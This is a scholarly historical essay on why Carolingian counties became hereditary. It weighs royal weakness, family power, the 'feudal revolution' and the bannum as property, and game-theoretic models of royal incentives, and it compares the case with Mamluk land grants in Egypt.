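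The family of Boso rose and fell even faster. Boso's father was a household officer of Louis the Pious. Boso gave his sister in marriage to Charles the Bald, married an emperor's daughter, and had himself crowned king in Provence in 879. His son Louis became emperor in 901, but Louis's enemies captured and blinded him in 905, before he had sons old enough to take his place.

Bouchard concludes that ambitious nobles had always wanted to leave their position to their sons, and that many failed. The wish for hereditary office was older than the weakness of kings, which counts against the idea that it grew out of vassalage or royal bankruptcy. She also sees closeness to the king as evidence against great clans, since men like Bernard and Boso would not have needed royal favour so much if they had had powerful kindreds behind them. This weakens the view that kings merely recognised families who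 were already in command.

### Vermandois, stronghold by stronghold

Werner's account of the house of Vermandois, in what is now Picardy, was a model of how a family built up hereditary power. The family descended from Charlemagne through King Bernard of Italy. In Werner's reconstruction, they held counties in northern France from the mid-ninth century, passed them down and added more, until Count Heribert II was powerful enough to hold a king prisoner. In *Family Continuity and Territorial Power in West Francia*, Lisson checks each step against the sources and finds very little inheritance.

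Bernard's son Pippin was in the Frankish kingdom by 834. Neither of the two chroniclers who mention him there calls him a count, although both regularly give other men their titles. Werner concluded that he was count of Senlis, partly because a man named Bernard held that town about fifty years later. Pippin's family used that name, but so did many unrelated families.

Pippin's son Heribert I first appears as count in a royal charter of 898. Two years earlier he had helped King Odo besiege Péronne and Saint-Quentin, the chief strongholds of the Vermandois, which then belonged to a brother of the count of Flanders. By 899 Heribert apparently held Péronne. Lisson thinks Odo may have given him the title and the strongholds as a reward. Werner also identified him as count of Soissons, because the charter calls him "count and abbot of this place" in connection with an abbey there. But another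 man, who held a second abbey in Soissons at about the same time, was also called count and abbot.

Heribert II captured King Charles the Simple in 923 and kept him in custody until Charles died at Péronne in 929. Even at the height of his power he had to share the Vermandois with others:

| Stronghold | Who held it, according to Lisson's sources |
|---|---|
| Péronne | Heribert II, by gift of King Radulf in 924; Radulf and Hugh the Great failed to take it in 932 |
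| Saint-Quentin | Heribert II in 923; Arnold of Douai from 931; Heribert again in 933, until Hugh the Great drove out his man and kept the place through 935 |
| Ham | A lord called Everard, then Heribert II from 932 |
| Clastres | The king, until Heribert's sons destroyed it in 944 |

Radulf gave Péronne to Heribert II about twenty years after Heribert's father died, which would hardly have been necessary if Heribert had simply inherited it. Heribert's gains outside the Vermandois were just as insecure. In 925 he had his son Hugh, who was not yet five, elected archbishop of Reims and ran the archbishopric himself, but Radulf deposed the boy in 931. Hugh returned in 940 and lost the see for good after 946. Heribert also held the castle of Laon, but only for about two years.

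His other sons mostly made their own way. In 938, while his father was alive and at odds with King Louis IV, Odo sided with the king and received command of Laon for a time. Robert became count of Troyes after the previous count, his father-in-law, died. Albert made peace with Louis in 949. The brothers quarrelled over their father's inheritance for three years until Hugh the Great resolved the dispute. They sometimes cooperated, and two of them built a fortress together in 953, but Lisson finds no settled family policy.

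Unlike the Etichonids, Heribert I's family did not keep hold of the same religious house either. Heribert I had been lay abbot of Saint-Crépin in Soissons, which meant that he controlled the abbey and its revenues as a layman. His grandsons gave it to the king shortly before 944, and one of them, Heribert III, is later recorded as lay abbot of another house in the city.

Nobody in the tenth century is known to have called any of these men count of Vermandois. The oldest example of the title is in a note on the back of a diploma dated 966, but the diploma is a forgery and the handwriting is from the early eleventh century. The first genuine charter with the title dates from between 1021 and 1043. Later chroniclers gave the title to the earlier Heriberts, and genealogists of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries then presented them as a dynasty. The Lorsch chronicler had done much the same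 for Cancor.

Lisson's case against the old family tree is strong, but it has limits. There was a count in every generation from Heribert I onwards, and Lisson accepts that the title may well have been inherited. Most of the detail comes from Flodoard of Reims, who recorded sieges and bargains year by year and had less reason to mention a castle that changed hands peacefully. The king, Hugh the Great and the count of Flanders also all had interests in the Vermandois, so a family there may have found it harder to establish itself than one in a remoter region. Lisson thinks that other famous dynasties might look just as doubtful if historians examined them similarly, but that can't be assumed.

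### The objection from the tenth century

By the middle of the tenth century, the rulers of Flanders and several other regions largely did as they liked, which no count had done under Charlemagne. This change is hard to explain if families had always held the counties.

Stone's work on the wives and widows of counts makes the objection more precise. Noblewomen owned and managed land throughout the period, so if counties had been family property, widows should have run them for their young sons. Stone finds no case of this under the Carolingians up to about 887. Several hundred records of court hearings survive from the eighth and ninth centuries, and before 900 the only women she finds presiding are queens and empresses. Sometimes a king gave a dead count's *honores* to someone outside the family. In the tenth century the pattern changed in several countries at once. Countess Ava of Cerdagne,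 widowed in 927, acted for her sons in Catalonia, and Duchess Judith governed Bavaria for hers after 955. In 990 the viscountess of Narbonne left the viscounty to her son in her will. Better survival of records could explain the change in Catalonia, which has thousands of charters from the tenth century and fewer than a hundred from before 850, but the same change appears in regions without such an increase.

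Stone describes the older system as one in which a few families had preferential access to office. Archbishop Hincmar of Reims still had this in mind in 882, when he advised the young King Carloman to let sons fill their fathers' posts "to the extent of their merit", which the king was to judge. According to Régine Le Jan, a French historian of the Frankish nobility, the shift towards passing on particular offices came in the 880s and after.

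Lisson accepts that politics became more local in the tenth century and that regional rulers drew away from the king to some extent, but replies that this happened gradually and that the Carolingians themselves set it off by giving trusted allies great wealth. Lisson cites Innes, Jennifer Davis's study of Charlemagne's government and work by Simon MacLean and Charles West. MacLean, as summarised by Chandler, also explains the revolts of the 880s. In the previous generation, several kings had ruled small kingdoms, so a magnate could easily get to see one. This became harder when Charles the Fat reunited the empire, and the nobles who rebelled wanted more access to a king. Hummer argues that in regions like Alsace the old order survived the dynasty.

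Another argument against this view is that the counts of Vermandois were still asking kings for offices in the 920s. When Count Roger of Laon died in 926, Heribert II of Vermandois asked King Radulf to give the county to one of his own sons, but Radulf gave it to Roger's son. Heribert was the most dangerous man in the region, so the king had good reason to prefer Roger's son, who then owed his county to the king's decision.

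These replies are good evidence against the idea that families suddenly seized royal office, but they do not show that nothing changed. The revisionists can explain why most counts came from the same few families under both strong and weak kings. But Stone's evidence about widows suggests that a family's claim to a particular county, which it could hold for a child or leave in a will, was new in the tenth century.

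### What the view predicts

If the revisionists are right, sons and other relatives should have followed counts into office fairly often under Charlemagne and Louis the Pious, without protest from the king. These successions should not have suddenly become more common when Charles the Bald ran short of land or after any single law. Kings should have been able to dismiss a count, but the replacement should usually have come from the same circle, with local land or a local wife. The dismissed man's family should often have kept its estates and recovered its position later. If a king regularly sent in outsiders with no local ties and they governed well, that would be strong evidence against this view.

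Unlike historians who believe in solid dynasties, Bouchard and Lisson also predict that many families would have lost their counties even in the tenth century, when kings were at their weakest. A family could lose its county through a childless death, a quarrel between brothers or a stronger neighbour. If so, royal weakness removed only one of several obstacles to inheritance.

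## The view that power itself became property around the year 1000

Some scholars think that the county itself changed between 800 and 1050. Historians who blame weak kings and those who stress strong families disagree about how families came to hold the counties, but both treat a county as much the same thing at both dates. A count's son who succeeded his father around 900 took over a post that included holding a public court, whereas a lord's son around 1100 might inherit the right to judge and tax the people of three villages, and he could sell that right. If this change from a post to a saleable right mattered most, hereditary counties were only an early step in it.

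The French historian Georges Duby gave this argument its classic form in 1953, in a book on the Mâconnais, the country around Mâcon in southern Burgundy. Later scholars used the term "feudal revolution" for the change he described, in which public justice gave way abruptly to private lordship around the year 1000. Historians still dispute whether this happened. Duby's book became what *Some reflections on violence, reconciliation and the “feudal revolution”* calls the "standard model" for the social and political history of France in this period.

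### The castellans of the Mâconnais

Duby chose one small province so that he could study its lay society closely. He concluded that the break-up of the Carolingian empire around 900 had made little difference there. The count of Mâcon still held a public court, which stayed essentially the same until about 980. Then most of the features commonly called feudal appeared together. *The ‘Feudal Revolution’ After All?*, a review article on four recent books, describes how the castellans had been gaining independence at the count's expense during the second half of the tenth century. They now judged and taxed the people around their castles on their own account. Duby saw the hierarchy of powers replaced by rival lords, each with his own followers.

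Duby distinguished two kinds of lordship. A lord who owned land could demand rent and labour from the tenants who lived on it (*seigneurie foncière*). A castellan also judged, fined and taxed neighbours who owned their own farms (*seigneurie banale*, from *bannum*, the right to command). In his view this power to command had belonged to the king, and the castellans usurped it. A county could pass from father to son without much effect on ordinary people, since the son inherited a court that was still public, but the great change came when men below the count took his powers and kept them.

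Other historians looked for the same change in their own regions. Pierre Bonnassie, who studied Catalonia, and others dated the break there and in Provence to between about 1020 and 1060. In 1980 Jean-Pierre Poly and Eric Bournazel combined the regional studies into a single model in *La mutation féodale*. In their model, lords usurped royal rights, noble families changed in structure, a new class of professional warriors arose, and the legal categories that had protected free peasants lost their meaning. The model also included the Peace of God, a movement in which churchmen tried to restrain violence.

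Thomas Bisson brought the thesis to English-speaking readers in 1994 with an article in the journal *Past and Present*. He emphasised violence, and argued that an explosion of unrestrained power began an age of lordship. He also insisted that public order had, in some sense, existed in the eleventh century. *After the Feudal Revolution* (Haack, Grabowsky and Patzold, 2025) describes this remark as deliberately controversial. His thesis depended on it, because lords could not have overthrown public order unless it had existed.

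### New words in the charters

Dominique Barthélemy accused Duby's followers of mistaking changes in scribes' vocabulary for changes in society, as with the words *miles* (soldier or knight) and *servus* (slave or serf). Suppose a scribe in 950 recorded a landowner by name alone, and another in 1020 called the man's grandson a *miles*. A historian might conclude that a class of knights had appeared in between, although both men had ridden to war in the same way. According to West's *Reframing the Feudal Revolution* (2013), Barthélemy replaced the feudal revolution with a "feudal revelation", in which the formal charters of the Carolingian age had hidden how lords behaved, and old practices became visible when scribes began to write differently.

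Barthélemy pointed out that Charlemagne and his successors constantly complained in their capitularies that the powerful oppressed the poor. "And in fact, did the so-called public institutions ever prevent this?" he asked. He also argued that historians could rarely prove that free peasant landowners had disappeared, and that nobles had distinguished themselves by fighting long before 1000. In his view lords argued in individual cases that someone was a serf when it suited them, but did not create a new serfdom.

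Barthélemy still thought that society changed, but not around 1000. He placed one set of changes around 888 or 900, when the empire collapsed and the principalities emerged, and another around 1100, with the growth of towns, bureaucratic government and scholastic learning. In his account, the rise of the princely families mattered more than anything the castellans did around 1000.

Stephen White made a more radical objection. He studied how people settled disputes and concluded that their methods were much the same before and after 1000, whatever order or violence the documents describe. He also thought that historians should expect change in pre-modern societies to be tentative. If he is right, Duby's case fails, because it depends on the count's court having stayed the same until 980 and then changed quickly.

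Barthélemy's criticism is convincing about violence, and West's own evidence supports it. West found Carolingian counts who made peasants build unnecessary forts, collected war taxes in peacetime and invented reasons to fine people. But a count who bullied his neighbours in 850 may not have owned the right to judge them or been able to sell it. Evidence of early violence therefore does not settle whether power later became property.

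The argument faded in the early 2000s, more because scholars had tired of it than because anyone had won. Haack and colleagues describe a recent revival. Their book includes a study by Isaac Smith that compares changes in wording with social change in the charters of Mâcon and Freising, returning to the issue on which Duby and Barthélemy disagreed.

### Fiefs and "feudal fragmentation"

Brandi (2023), in *Féodalité, seigneurie, féodalisme*, shows that Duby repeatedly called the word "feudal" unsuitable for the society of the eleventh and twelfth centuries. He kept using it because other medievalists did, but pointed out each time how arbitrary it was.

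Susan Reynolds attacked the underlying ideas in *Fiefs and Vassals* (1994). In the textbook sense, a fief is land that a vassal holds from a lord in return for service. According to Ghosh (2014), in a review of West's book, Reynolds argued that neither "fief" nor "vassal" is a useful term for this period. She insisted on distinguishing between words, concepts and things. For example, a man who called someone *senior* was often only being polite, so historians cannot infer a uniform bond between lord and vassal from the word. Her book encouraged medievalists to give up legalistic accounts of the period. West (2015), in *Lordship in Ninth-Century Francia*, reports wide agreement that vassalage, as a formal institution, is more a creation of legally minded historians than a feature of the early Middle Ages.

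The phrase "feudal fragmentation" describes power breaking into small pieces and implies that fiefs caused this, as kings granted land and authority to counts, who granted parts of both to castellans, until the king had little left. Reynolds's argument undermines that explanation but not the description. A castellan near Mâcon could judge his neighbours whether or not anyone had granted him his castle as a fief.

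West agrees with most of this, but notes that the word *feudum* begins to appear in many kinds of source in the eleventh and twelfth centuries, when landholding and personal dependence became more closely connected. He thinks homage, the ceremony in which a man acknowledged a lord, connected them. Ghosh finds little evidence of what homage meant in practice at this date. If West is right, fiefs in the textbook sense spread after royal power had retreated, so they cannot have caused the retreat.

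### From public office to private right between Marne and Moselle

West proposed a different explanation after studying the region between the Marne and the Moselle, which includes Reims, Troyes, Metz and Trier. It had been a heartland of Carolingian power, and from the tenth century it lay on the edges of both the French and German kingdoms. West began with the ninth century, which he complained both sides in the debate had largely neglected. He took up earlier suggestions by Chris Wickham, who saw the feudal revolution as a process in which social relations became more formal, and by Matthew Innes, who thought that people after 1000 increasingly regarded power as property.

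In West's account, Carolingian kings tried to define who held what authority. The *mallum* had been a traditional meeting of free Franks, but between the late eighth and the ninth century the word came to mean a court under the count. Kings chose the bishops, and bishops examined parish priests and could remove unfit ones. Formal titles clarified the standing of great men. The kings also wanted to protect the poor by setting limits on the powerful, and West thinks they often succeeded.

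Much of a lord's power was still undefined. A count might force a peasant to work for him, but neither could have said exactly what right he was using. West describes ninth-century estates as "not so much owned as dominated". Ghosh disagrees. A lord could coerce people and also own the land they worked, and Ghosh thinks monasteries drew up surveys of their estates, listing what the workers owed, because they believed the land belonged to them.

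Kings withdrew from the region in the late ninth century, after Lothar II died without an heir in 869 and Charles the Fat lost power in 887. West argues that great families no longer thought they needed royal backing to dominate their neighbours. Carolingian rule had given them titles, courts and a recognised place in society, which no longer depended on the king. Ghosh doubts that nobles could simply ignore the king. He thinks they could do so only if kings could no longer force them to obey or had lost interest in the region, and West rejects both explanations.

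In some places, a strong king could still reclaim land that a noble family had held for decades. In the early tenth century, local nobles took over estates of the abbeys of Stavelot and Malmedy, on the northern edge of West's region. According to Nicolas Schroeder's history of the two abbeys, the kings of Otto I's dynasty later recovered part of this land and stopped the monasteries from granting out fiefs, to avoid losing it again.

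In the tenth century, the county became a fixed territory. The older word *pagus* had loosely described a stretch of country, without a firm link to any one count. *Comitatus* came to mean an area with boundaries, and counts had fixed residences, which no source records for the Carolingian period.

From the 1060s the *bannum*, the right to command people in matters of justice, taxation and military service, became property. Lords could buy it, sell it and go to court over it, separately from the land. Lords of single villages appeared, and more men took surnames, usually from places. Lords had long used such powers informally, and in West's words they now put them "on a formal footing".

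In 800 the fictional Count Rotger could frighten a free farmer into mending the count's barn, but he could not have sold this power to a neighbour, because nobody could have said what the neighbour had bought. A lord of 1100 who owned the *bannum* of the farmer's village could sell it and keep his own fields there. The buyer could defend his purchase in court against Rotger's descendants.

West's explanation depends on the connection between these two dates. To control their officers, Carolingian kings had made authority clearer by naming it, limiting it and attaching it to particular people. But a right with a name and limits is also easier to inherit, divide and sell. Ghosh sums up the argument as "success bred irrelevance". West claims only that his reading fits the evidence well, not that it is the only possible one or that the outcome was fixed in advance.

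The outcome varied within his region. In Upper Lotharingia, in the east, dukes drew much of their income from acting as advocates, laymen who judged cases on behalf of churches. But rival lords were advocates too, with equally strong rights in their own districts. In Champagne, in the west, advocates mattered less, and by the twelfth century the counts had gained more control over local resources. Ghosh points out that very large principalities arose elsewhere in the German kingdom even though advocates were important there.

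### Hincmar of Laon and his men

A quarrel at Laon in the 860s shows how people argued about land and service before anyone had closely defined the rights involved. In 858 the young Hincmar became bishop of Laon, in the church province of his uncle and namesake, Archbishop Hincmar of Reims. The bishop fell out with both his uncle and Charles the Bald, and lost his post in 871. Because uncle and nephew kept copies of their letters, unusually full records of the bishop's lay followers survive.

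West estimates that the bishop had thirty or forty of these men. They escorted him, carried his letters, evicted people from his land and did the military service he owed the king. In return he gave them benefices. Many of their fathers had held benefices from earlier bishops, and a promising son might receive land while his father was alive. As the archbishop put it, "Unless the calf is fed, the ox will not be yoked to the plough." But a father's benefice did not pass to his son until the bishop renewed it.

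One of the men, Grivo, had received twelve farms in addition to what his father had held. When the bishop ordered him to carry letters to Rome, Grivo heard a rumour that the bishop only wanted him to pay to be let off the journey, and he refused. The bishop denied the rumour and offered to excuse him from all later errands if he would go this once. They failed to agree, and Grivo, who expected to lose his benefice, told his neighbours to help themselves to timber from its woods. By the bishop's account, his envoys found the place full of peasants cutting down trees.

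The bishop took back another benefice from a man called Ragenard. He complained that Ragenard had not come to see him for years, had sold the woodland and had damaged the church. In both cases the bishop told a story of lost trust rather than citing a rule that the man had broken, and the outcome depended on whose story people believed.

From August 868 several of the men complained to King Charles that the bishop had taken their benefices unfairly. Charles ordered the bishop to explain himself before a panel of lay judges. The judges found for Ariulf, Amalbert, Eligius and Liudo's son, and Charles gave Eligius a written order for the return of his benefice. The results for Grivo and Ragenard are unclear. Charles regarded the men as free Franks who owed him military service directly, whatever they owed the bishop. He sent *missi* to make them swear loyalty to him, and in 869 he ruled at Pîtres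 that bishops who treated laymen unjustly would answer to the king.

The bishop replied that only he could decide what to do with his church's land. He relied on old church law and on the False Decretals, recent forgeries that greatly strengthened the position of bishops. This is a small parallel to West's explanation, since the Carolingians had done much to define the office of bishop and Hincmar used a sharp definition of it to try to keep the king out. He failed because in 868 the king was still strong enough to stop him.

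Peter McKeon, who wrote a book on the bishop, thought Charles's real reason for punishing him was that the bishop knew of secret plans to take Lothar II's kingdom. West finds the evidence for this secret weak. Politics may explain why the king acted so forcefully, but not why several men of modest standing expected a royal court to hear them.

Later kings had much less to do with the bishopric. Around the year 1000 someone at Laon copied out a text that banned violence in the diocese at certain times. Only the king could fight in these periods, but the text treated him and his men as outsiders riding through. The bishop's followers were by then more secure, and their rights had become easier to describe:

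| Date | What charters from Laon record |
|---|---|
| 969 | The bishop cannot persuade his knights to give back a piece of land |
| 974 | Gislebert, the bishop's standard-bearer, gets permission to give his land to the monastery of Saint-Vincent |
| About 1046 | The knight Garnerus has used an *advocatio*, which he holds as a benefice, to take unfair dues from the cathedral's lands |
| 1116 | The bishop has a law court of his own, the first known reference to one |
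| 1142 | Knights at Éparcy keep their fiefs when the land changes hands, and do homage to the new owner |

Garnerus held a power over land that belonged to someone else. West finds nothing so abstract in the letters about Grivo and his companions. However, West is comparing letters from a bitter quarrel with charters from a later period, since few of Laon's Carolingian charters survive. Barthélemy could reply that the change is partly in the kinds of document that historians have.

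### Dates, sales and lawsuits

The date when castellans began to hold the *bannum* can help decide between West and Duby. If castellans seized it from a failing public authority, as Duby argued, it should appear in their hands soon after that authority failed. Between the Marne and the Moselle, royal power declined in the late ninth and tenth centuries, but the *bannum* first appears as a lord's right in the 1060s. Duby's defenders could reply that lords used it long before anyone wrote it down. But this borrows Barthélemy's argument about documents, and makes it harder to show that anything sudden happened around 1000. The best evidence for Duby would be a record from between about 950 and 1050 in which a count complained that a named castellan had taken over his court. Duby and West studied different regions, and each could be right about his own.

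Northern Italy fits Duby's mechanism better than the Marne and Moselle, but at a later date. Alessio Fiore, whose work *The ‘Feudal Revolution’ After All?* reviews, finds that Carolingian-style courts and hierarchies lasted there until the 1050s. The death of Emperor Henry III in 1056 left a child on the throne, and war between kings and popes followed. Within decades of the collapse, between about 1080 and 1130, lords established territorial power over their neighbours, including free landowners. West left Italy out of his comparisons because he suspected that events there had followed a different timetable.

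If Barthélemy is right, scribes changed their vocabulary while people went on behaving as before. West's best evidence against this is that people in the late eleventh and twelfth centuries brought lawsuits over the *bannum* of a kind that had not existed earlier. They also bought and sold it, and distinguished it from the dues a landowner took from his tenants. A new word alone would not have given anyone a reason to pay for the right. A single ninth-century sale, will or lawsuit over the power to judge people, apart from any land, would seriously damage West's case. The viscountess of Narbonne's will of 990 comes close, but she bequeathed a whole office, in a southern region that West did not study.

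The sale of judicial rights made it harder for a king to recover his authority than the inheritance of counties had. If a count died without an heir around 900, the king could still appoint a successor to the whole post. By 1100 a new count might find that other families had bought or inherited many of the rights that once came with the post. How securely nobles held their power also affected how they used it. Paolo Tomei shows that nobles around Lucca in Tuscany held royal estates that a ruler could take back, which may explain why the Carolingian elite had less reason to build castles or demand more from the peasants.

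Even if West has correctly described how power became property, he may be wrong about the cause. Ghosh points out that England, which the Carolingians never ruled, changed in many of the same ways, including economic growth from the eighth century and more centralised government from the early twelfth. He suspects that a growing surplus of food and goods mattered more than Carolingian reform, because lords competed for it and found new ways to collect it. West would have a stronger case if judicial rights became saleable earlier, or more completely, in places where Carolingian kings had worked hardest to define them.

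## The view that kings had good reasons to let offices be inherited

In the explanations so far, kings lost their counties because they were poor, because they depended on great families, or because authority became something lords could sell. Sociologists and economists have also suggested that a capable king with plenty of land might still have let a count's son inherit, because the king would have lost more than he gained by refusing. If so, the fact that a king confirmed an heir is poor evidence that he was weak.

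The German sociologist Max Weber laid the groundwork for this view in *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1922. He called a state patrimonial when its ruler governed it as an extension of his own household, through officials who depended on him personally. A ruler can feed a few such officials at his table, but in a large territory he must let them live far away on income from land, fees or a share of the dues, which they collect themselves. Weber thought that officials in this position tended to appropriate their posts, coming to hold the office and its income as a right that the ruler could no longer withdraw at will. Rulers resisted this by keeping terms short, moving officials around and sending inspectors. Of these methods, Charlemagne relied mainly on inspectors, and many of his counts stayed in one place for decades.

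Weber's account clearly explains why a count would want to appropriate his post and how he might do it, but it is less helpful on why a king who foresaw this would agree to it.

### What a king could promise a governor

Moral hazard is economists' term for the temptation to act badly when someone else suffers the harm and cannot fully observe or punish the behavior. For example, a count who took bribes to excuse men from the army kept the money and left the king with a smaller army.

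The economist Roger Myerson, in *Moral Hazard in High Office and the Dynamics of Aristocracy* (2015), considered a prince whose governors could rebel or steal in secret, either of which might cause an expensive crisis. A governor who controls troops and revenue will behave only if his post is worth more to him than anything he could do without it. The prince could pay him this extra amount every year, but it is cheaper to hold most of it back and let the debt build up while the governor serves well, because the same unpaid reward deters him from misconduct year after year. In time the prince owes his long-serving governors so much that they become an entrenched aristocracy. Princes may therefore have granted nobles their privileges because this was the cheapest way to secure good behaviour, rather than because the nobles took them by force.

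Myerson's argument concerns what a governor himself can expect, but it can be extended to his sons. At sixty, the fictional Count Rotger has few years of income left to lose, so he has little reason not to strip the king's estates. If the king has promised the county to Rotger's son Hugo, Rotger has his son's inheritance to protect until he dies, and the king gives up nothing in the meantime.

When Rotger dies, the king has already received his service and can break his promise by giving the county to someone who offers more. If other counts expect the king to do this, they will not believe similar promises, so the promises will not keep them honest.

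*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) had already analysed this kind of temptation. In its model, a leader wins power with the help of captains, who fight for him because he promises them an income if he wins. After the victory he can govern without them until the next challenger appears, and he would like to keep their share. No court can force him to pay, so the captains will believe his promise only if they can make him worse off for breaking it.

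In Myerson's example, a ruler collects 90 a year and faces a challenger about once every five years. Fighting costs each captain 5, and two sides of equal size are equally likely to win. Competition between leaders leads each of them to recruit 30 captains and pay each captain 2.5 a year. By Myerson's formulas, a captain's place is then worth 10 to him in peacetime, after allowing for future battles and for the lower value of distant income. On the eve of a battle he has an even chance of keeping it, so its expected value is 5, which equals his cost of fighting.

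The ruler pays out 75 a year and keeps 15, which is worth 100 to him in total if he continues. If he stops paying, he keeps all 90 a year until the next challenger defeats him, which is worth 360. The threat that his captains will stay at home next time is therefore too weak to make him keep paying. But if a single captain's complaint would lead the whole court to depose him at once, he gains nothing by cheating, so he pays. A leader does better by submitting to such a court, because otherwise nobody will fight for him. In the same example, a leader whose captains never learn how he treats the others cannot recruit anyone once his rivals have more than about 12 captains.

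Myerson calls the standards that supporters enforce in this way a leader's "personal constitution". These standards can be unwritten and can cover any obligation the supporters take seriously. The model does not require a son's succession to be one of these obligations, but it becomes one if the magnates start to regard passing over a deserving son as cheating his father.

They also have a selfish reason to object. Myerson points out that courtiers must monitor the leader's recruiting, because a leader who can freely find new supporters has no need to reward the old ones. A count with no interest in Rotger's county could still object to a stranger getting it, since the king might replace the count's own son as easily. But a leader can cheat someone the courtiers regard as an outsider without losing their trust, so an upstart's son would be less safe than Hugo.

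The bishop of Laon's men could take their complaints against him to the king. Myerson notes that a lord's superior can settle such disputes. A king had no superior on earth, so his counts had to rely on one another in disputes with him.

Myerson's 2008 model fits the Carolingians only loosely. It concerns the men who put a ruler in power. Counts did this when the sons of Louis the Pious fought over the empire, but they also governed districts. Myerson also assumes that a ruler can manage without his captains between battles. A Carolingian king needed his counts every year to hold courts and raise troops, so he had less to gain from cheating them than Myerson's ruler did. This dependence also gave the counts more say over who became a count.

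### Hugo's succession in numbers

A simple calculation with invented figures illustrates how a king could end up always confirming sons in their fathers' offices without ever deciding to.

Suppose the king would gain 20 by replacing Hugo with a more useful man. There is a 0.3 chance that Hugo's family will resist, and the king would lose 40 in putting down the resistance. That is an average loss of 12, so he still gains 8 by replacing Hugo. Now suppose that a rival king rules next door, and there is a 0.1 chance that the family will go over to him with enough land and men to leave the first king 150 worse off. This adds an average loss of 15, so the king does better to confirm Hugo.

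| When Rotger dies | Calculation | King's average gain from replacing Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| No rival, and sons have no settled claim | 20 − (0.3 × 40) | 8 |
| A rival king rules next door | 20 − (0.3 × 40) − (0.1 × 150) | −7 |
| The rival has gone, but everyone expects sons to succeed | 20 − (0.6 × 40) | −4 |

While the rival is a threat, the king confirms one son after another, and each decision is sensible. After twenty years, people expect sons to succeed their fathers. Hugo's followers, who might once have accepted a new count, now think the king is robbing him, and some other counts with sons of their own will help. The chance of resistance rises to 0.6, and the king would lose 4 on average by replacing Hugo, even though the rival has died and his kingdom has fallen apart. Rotger's family now has a firm hold on the county, although the king is no poorer than before and has issued no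 law.

If one refusal were enough to break the habit and bring the chance of resistance back down to 0.3, the king could accept the loss of 4 and more than recover it at the next vacancy. But he can't be sure that one would be enough, and an elderly king would bear the loss while his successor got the gain. A young king with a secure throne has the best reason to refuse.

The result also depends on the figures. If the king lost 30 from resistance instead of 40, replacing Hugo would leave him 4 worse off while the rival was there but 2 better off after the rival had gone, even with a 0.6 chance of resistance. The custom would then not outlast the rival. Nobody has real figures for 850, so the example shows only that a habit of confirming sons could outlive its cause.

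### The value of secure tenure

A king might also have gained from a count who felt secure. Young's *The political economy of feudalism in medieval Europe* (2020) describes medieval lords as holders of political property rights, meaning rights to govern that they held as their own, and as residual claimants, who kept whatever their lordship yielded after costs. Such a lord profits from a new mill or a safer road. If his son will succeed him, he also has a reason to clear woodland that will not produce a good crop until after his death. A county that yields more can support more soldiers for the king.

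Young mainly asks why traditions of political and economic liberty lasted in western Europe. He answers that many holders of power, each with something of his own to trade, bargained their way towards better government, and he thinks such bargains are unlikely where people do not feel secure in their rights. Salter and Young's *The Medieval Constitution of Liberty* (2023) applies this argument to the period from the Germanic settlements in the Roman Empire through Carolingian rule to the High Middle Ages. Both works explain the consequences of divided power better than they explain a king's decision about a dead count's office. If they are right, secure lords brought benefits that no ninth-century king could have foreseen, so those benefits cannot have been the king's reason for confirming Hugo.

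A lord can also increase his district's yield by squeezing the people in it, and a king may not mind. Myerson (2021), in *Local agency costs of political centralization*, shows that an autocrat may prefer to keep an official who diverts money from public services, provided that the official passes on a share. The autocrat starts to value better services only when people cut back the investments he taxes. By this reasoning, Charlemagne had a stronger motive to stop counts from ruining royal estates, because the loss was his own, than to stop them from bullying free farmers. His capitularies condemned both, so he either cared about more than revenue or worried about losing the free farmers who served in his army.

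### Land grants in Mamluk Egypt

Egypt under the Mamluk sultans shows how men behaved when a state tried to rule out inheritance altogether. The Mamluks, who governed Egypt from 1250 to 1517, were slave soldiers whom the regime bought abroad as children, trained together and made its ruling class. *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt* (Blaydes 2018) explains that a commander received the revenue of between one and ten villages, kept about a third and used the rest to support his soldiers. He usually lived in Cairo. His grant, or *iqta'*, was temporary, and the state moved holders around so that they would not form local ties.

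A Mamluk's sons could not become Mamluks, since in principle only recruits from abroad could join the ruling class. Many could hope for no more than a place in an auxiliary force and, after a long wait, a smaller grant. Direct inheritance of an *iqta'* was extremely rare. These limits stopped commanders from building local family power like that of the Etichonids in Alsace, and the Mamluk regime was one of the great powers of its time.

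Blaydes argues that the rule also discouraged commanders from planning for the long term. A man who would hold a village for only a few years had little reason to spend money on it, although the state maintained the main canals. More importantly, he had little reason to care what happened to the regime after his death, and he needed another way to provide for his children.

In one popular method, a commander returned his grant to the army office, bought the land back as private property, and placed it in a religious endowment, or *waqf*, with his descendants as hereditary administrators. The state could easily seize private property but was more reluctant to take endowed land. Charlemagne had complained about a very similar trick at Nijmegen.

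Blaydes measured the change with government land surveys from 1376 and 1480. A feddan was about 0.64 hectares. In the table below, the lower figure for each kind of holding counts only villages that had no other kind, and the higher figure adds the whole of every village where it appeared alongside others.

| Kind of holding | Feddans in 1376 | Feddans in 1480 |
|---|---|---|
| Service grants (*iqta'*) | 692,027 to 834,203 | 65,253 to 822,975 |
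| Religious endowments | 76,345 to 143,052 | 161,645 to 806,312 |
| The sultan's own land | 248,929 to 283,970 | 25,294 to 94,343 |
| Bureau that paid the sultan's own Mamluk troops | 1,611 to 3,846 | 336,450 to 393,622 |

Endowments grew, since even the lowest figure for 1480 is above the highest for 1376. The decline of service grants is less certain. They lost more than nine-tenths of their land by the lower figures and almost none by the higher ones. The range is so wide because many villages contained several kinds of holding by 1480, and the survey did not record how much land belonged to each. The sultan's own land shrank sharply, but the bureau that paid his troops gained more than he lost, so some of his land probably just moved from one government account to another.

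Changes in individual villages support Blaydes's argument better than the totals do. She traced 503 villages made up entirely of service grants in 1376. By 1480 about half of them contained both grants and endowments, and another 18 per cent had endowments but no grants. Large villages were far more likely to be mixed than small ones. Blaydes concludes that commanders could rarely take over the most valuable villages whole and took parts of them instead.

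She thinks this left the sultans with too little revenue to withstand other shocks. She accepts that the Portuguese also did damage when they broke Egypt's hold on the spice trade at about the same time. She gives less weight to the Black Death, because its worst outbreak came in 1347 and 1348, nearly thirty years before the first survey. Still, the regime survived for more than two and a half centuries, longer than the Carolingians held the western Frankish crown, so it did not collapse quickly under a bad rule.

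The Egyptian case supports part of the argument for letting sons inherit. Men whose sons could not have their posts acquired land instead, which harmed the regime. But Frankish counts were already converting benefices into allods in 806, even though many of them could reasonably hope that their sons would become counts. The Carolingians also lacked a supply of foreign recruits with no relatives in the country. Their nearest equivalent was the clergy, whom Blaydes also compares to the Mamluks, because a celibate man could not found a dynasty. But even bishops had families, as the two Hincmars, uncle and nephew, showed.

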